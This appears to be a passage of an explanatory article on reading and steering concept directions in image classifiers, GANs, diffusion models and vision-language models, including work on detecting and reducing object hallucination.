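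The check also helps to interpret failures. When trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", the wording classifier got every statement wrong, presumably because it had learned to label sentences that start with a big number as true. The 13B model's probe was right only 7% of the time, so it may have learned something similar. The 70B model's probe was right 55% of the time, well above the wording classifier but hardly better than guessing.

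## Does the method work for images, multimodal models and diffusion models?

Researchers have tested reading, which uses a direction to measure what a model represents, in image classifiers, an older kind of image generator, and models that answer questions about pictures. In diffusion models, which many current image generators use, they have mostly tested editing, so there is less evidence that reading works.

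### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to test whether stripes influenced a network's decision to label a photograph as a zebra. The researchers run photos of striped things and a set of random photos through the network, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets' activations at one layer. The *concept activation vector* v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped photos' activations.

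So far this is an ordinary probe. The next step measures how the network's zebra score would respond if the activation moved slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

f(x) is the activation for photo x, h computes the zebra score from that activation, and the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so moving the activation slightly toward "stripes" would raise the zebra score. The overall result is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive.

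This partly answers the objection that a network may not use what a probe can decode, because S depends on the network's output. But the result depends only on the sign of S for each photo, so a tiny positive influence in every photo would give the maximum score of 1.

Any set of photos, even a random one, produces some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photos, and keep a concept only if its results differ consistently from 0.5. At one layer, this test rejected a high result for "dotted" in zebras.

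The researchers also checked the method on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each one had relied on the picture itself, and the concept vectors gave closely matching results. Fifty people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

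Concept activation vectors have confounds too. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, so the vector probably reflected business suits.

### Directions in image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) generated 500,000 faces and had a separate network score each one for five attributes. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear classifier on most of them to predict the attribute from the latent code alone.

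| Test faces | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 held-out extreme faces | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| 480,000 random faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The directions can be used to read the attributes, but they work much less well on ordinary faces than a test on clear-cut examples suggests. Part of this gap may come from wrong labels, since the scoring network is less reliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces.

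Adding a direction to the code edits the face, often with side effects. For example, making a face older also tended to make it male. The age and gender directions had a cosine similarity of 0.49, close to the correlation of 0.42 between the two attributes in the generated faces. The side effects probably come from the training photos, in which older people and people with glasses are more often men.

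Projecting the gender direction out of the age direction largely stopped age edits from also changing gender. The same fix failed for glasses in a second latent space of StyleGAN, a newer generator. Moving along the age direction there added glasses even though that direction was almost at right angles to the eyeglasses direction, so the projection removed almost nothing. A cosine similarity near zero therefore doesn't guarantee that two directions have separate effects.

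### A cartoon face in CLIP

Zou and colleagues ran one small test on images. They used pictures of a cartoon character called Mery and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. For each of six emotions, they ran LAT on 512 images to find a direction between the emotion and a neutral face, then tested that direction on 128 images.

| Happiness | Fear | Anger | Surprise | Sadness | Disgust |
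|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.2% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 68.8% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

Each figure is for the best of 12 layers, and the paper doesn't mention using separate images to choose that layer. This inflates the results. If guessing is right half the time, a layer with no information about the emotion would average 50% on 128 images, with a standard error of 4.4 points. The best of 12 such layers would average about 57% if their errors were independent, and would reach 60.9% roughly one time in ten.

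The top four results are too high to be due to chance, but those for sadness and disgust are doubtful. Even 74% is a modest score for telling a happy cartoon face from a neutral one.

Later work suggests that CLIP contains more emotional information than this test found. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026) trained a regression on CLIP's features to predict how people rate places. The regression accounted for 86.5% of the variation in pleasantness and 80.7% in arousal, compared with 77.6% and 74.5% for the next-best image network. But it learned from labelled ratings, and it predicted how a place affects viewers rather than recognizing an expression.

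### One picture, many steps

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from pictures. In training, it sees mixtures of the form

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

and predicts the noise. At a = 0.01, the picture has a weight of 0.1 and the noise a weight of 0.995. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step.

A diffusion model runs its network again at every step, so a researcher has to choose a step as well as a layer. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) notes that each timestep has its own latent space. The choice matters because early steps set the layout of a picture and late steps refine its details. For this reason, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) uses different steering vectors for different groups of steps.

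Some concepts may be unreadable while the image is still mostly noise. *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared activations for hazy and clear photos and found only irregular patterns at the noisiest steps, but *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that clusters for different artists stayed separate at all four noise levels it tested.

### Where researchers look for directions in diffusion models

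Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a small grid and then expands it again. Researchers call the activations at the narrowest point *h-space*. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues studied a face model whose h-space has 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 numbers per denoising step. They computed the mean differences in h-space between faces with and without an attribute, and added them at every step. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes an earlier method, Asyrp, as editing only during the early, noisy steps.

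Haas and colleagues needed only a few labelled faces to find a smile direction in h-space, but more than 200 when they used the starting noise instead. Using PCA, they also found directions for pose, age and gender without labels, but the results were harder to interpret for churches and bedrooms, which are less uniform than aligned faces. The bottleneck doesn't hold all the information about an image, because some connections in a U-Net bypass it. Swapping the bottleneck activations of two faces swapped their gender but left the backgrounds in place.

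The mean differences were badly entangled. The table shows how much adding the eyeglasses direction changed each attribute, as judged by CLIP.

| Direction added | Glasses | Smile | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| After projecting out the other four | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The original direction changed apparent age twice as much as it changed glasses. Projection removed most of the effect on age and gender, but the effect on hats more than doubled.

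**Text embeddings.** Newer image models often use transformers, which have no such bottleneck. *SHIFT* (2026) compares prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". It computes one difference vector from the text encoder's summary of the prompt and others from the text tokens' activations inside the image model. Prompt Sliders, which *FreeSliders* (2025) uses for comparison, instead trains a new embedding for a concept and varies its strength.

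**Small adapters.** Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train thin add-on matrices of the same kind as in LoRRA. The training uses opposite prompts, but it contrasts the model's noise predictions ε instead of its activations. For an age slider, the target is

new ε("person") = ε("person") + η[ε("old person") − ε("young person")]

where η sets the strength. One pair of prompts can bring in unwanted changes, such as a change of race along with age. To prevent this, they add the name of each race to both prompts and sum the resulting contrasts, so that race is the same on both sides. After training, a user can multiply the adapter by any number to make the effect stronger or weaker. The adapter stays off for the first steps, which preserves the layout.

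The age slider raised the picture's CLIP score, which measures how well it matches the desired description, by 3.93, compared with 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt, an earlier editing method. It also changed the picture less (0.06 against 0.15 on a measure of visual difference). For rust, the two methods had nearly the same effect on the CLIP score, but the slider again changed the picture less.

These are all tests of editing. A slider is a change to the weights, so it can't score a new picture. Haas and colleagues tested their directions by the faces the edits produced. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) comes closer to reading, because it records bottleneck activations for different text prompts to study a model's biases. It has to reduce the influence of the step and the random seed, which also change the activations. A stronger test of reading would extract a direction, fix the step, and report an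 AUROC on new pictures from a different source.

### Do words and pictures share directions?

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. A vision network turns each image into a series of vectors, one per patch, and the language model processes these alongside the text tokens. If a reading vector computed from text also worked on images, researchers could write contrasting sentences instead of collecting contrasting images, which are much harder to match.

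Wybitul and colleagues compared vectors for the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photos of each fruit. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3 4B, each vector was on average more similar to photos of its own fruit. But between about layers 15 and 22 of 34, both vectors were more similar to random noise than to either kind of photo. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, had no such gap. The test covers only two concepts, and because it compares averages, it doesn't show how often a single photo would be classified correctly.

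Their main experiment covers more than 100 concepts. They start from a plain gray image and adjust it over 600 rounds until the activations it produces at a chosen layer point in the same direction as the word's vector. An optimizer can easily find meaningless patterns that work on only one model, so they randomly shift the image and add noise along the way. They then ask GPT-5 what the picture shows.

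When the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognized about 70% of the seasons, half of the animals and activities, and 30% of the celebrations at layer 1. Recognition fell nearly to zero at layers 15 and 20 and partly recovered in later layers. Without the category in the question, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals, at about 45% in layer 1.

The result for seasons is weaker than it looks, because there are only four seasons and a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Some of the pictures also contained written words describing the concept, so those matches may be between a word and a picture of a word. And an entire vision network has already processed the picture before it reaches layer 1 of the language model. Still, the animal results are good evidence that some words and pictures share directions very early in the language model.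 Failing to find a matching picture is less informative, because the optimization may have missed one that exists.

In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested whether text and image generation share steering vectors in three models that produce both. They computed each vector as the mean difference across 100 pairs of sentences or edited images, then added it while the model generated the other kind of output. In UniAR, these transferred vectors had 84% as much effect on images, and 74% as much on text, as vectors computed from the same kind of data as the output. A vector for formal language also made the clothing in generated images more formal.

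In the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, by an average of 10% and 20% respectively. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak image vectors. Text vectors for emotion transferred best, while those for left versus right failed in almost every setting. Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether a text vector could classify images, so these results are evidence only about steering.

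### Objects that aren't there

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, such as a fork beside a plate of food. These errors are convenient for testing readings because anyone can check the description against the picture.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) trains linear probes to recognize objects from activations in the vision network, the connecting layer and each layer of the language model. It trains them on normal images and tests them on counterfactual ones to find where in the model biases from the training data become dominant.

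*CLOSE* (2026) scores each object the model mentions, using a linear function of the activation at the first token of the object's name. The scores were best at layers about halfway through every model tested. The method trains on approximate labels from four signals, such as the model's confidence in the word, instead of human labels. It reached 90 to 94% of the performance of a fully labelled probe, but like LAT, it used labelled examples to choose the layers.

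Using activations as well also worked better than only asking the model whether the object is there. *CLOSE* grouped mentions by how strongly the model answered "yes". Within a group, the answer alone separated real objects from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77, and adding activations raised this to 0.65 to 0.86. The answer-only scores are a poor measure of how good the answers are overall, because mentions in the same group have similar answers by design.

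Other hallucination detectors don't look for a single direction. *HALP* (2026) uses small neural networks to predict a hallucination before the model writes anything. *HaloProbe* (2026) combines activations with outside information, such as an object's position in the text and whether the model has mentioned it before. On one model, *HaloProbe* beat the previous best detector by over 3 points of AUROC. Both papers are evidence that activations help detect hallucinations, but they don't show that a contrastive reading vector would be enough.

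Reducing hallucinations is harder than detecting them. *VIB-Probe* (2026) weakens a few attention heads when it detects a high risk of hallucination. Steering has had more problems. *Revis* (2026) found that a common kind of anti-hallucination vector overlaps with the model's language habits, and that performance collapsed when the vector was applied at high strengths. Projecting out the language component reduced hallucinations while preserving general reasoning.

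*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) found that the steering method VTI also changes how likely the model is to end its answer, and that another, Nullu, changes how often it uses particular words. These side effects can distort a popular score, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. If 5% of object mentions are wrong and the errors are independent, 40% of descriptions that mention ten objects will contain an error, but only 23% of those that mention five. A vector that only made the model stop sooner could therefore lower the score by almost half without making its mentions any more accurate.
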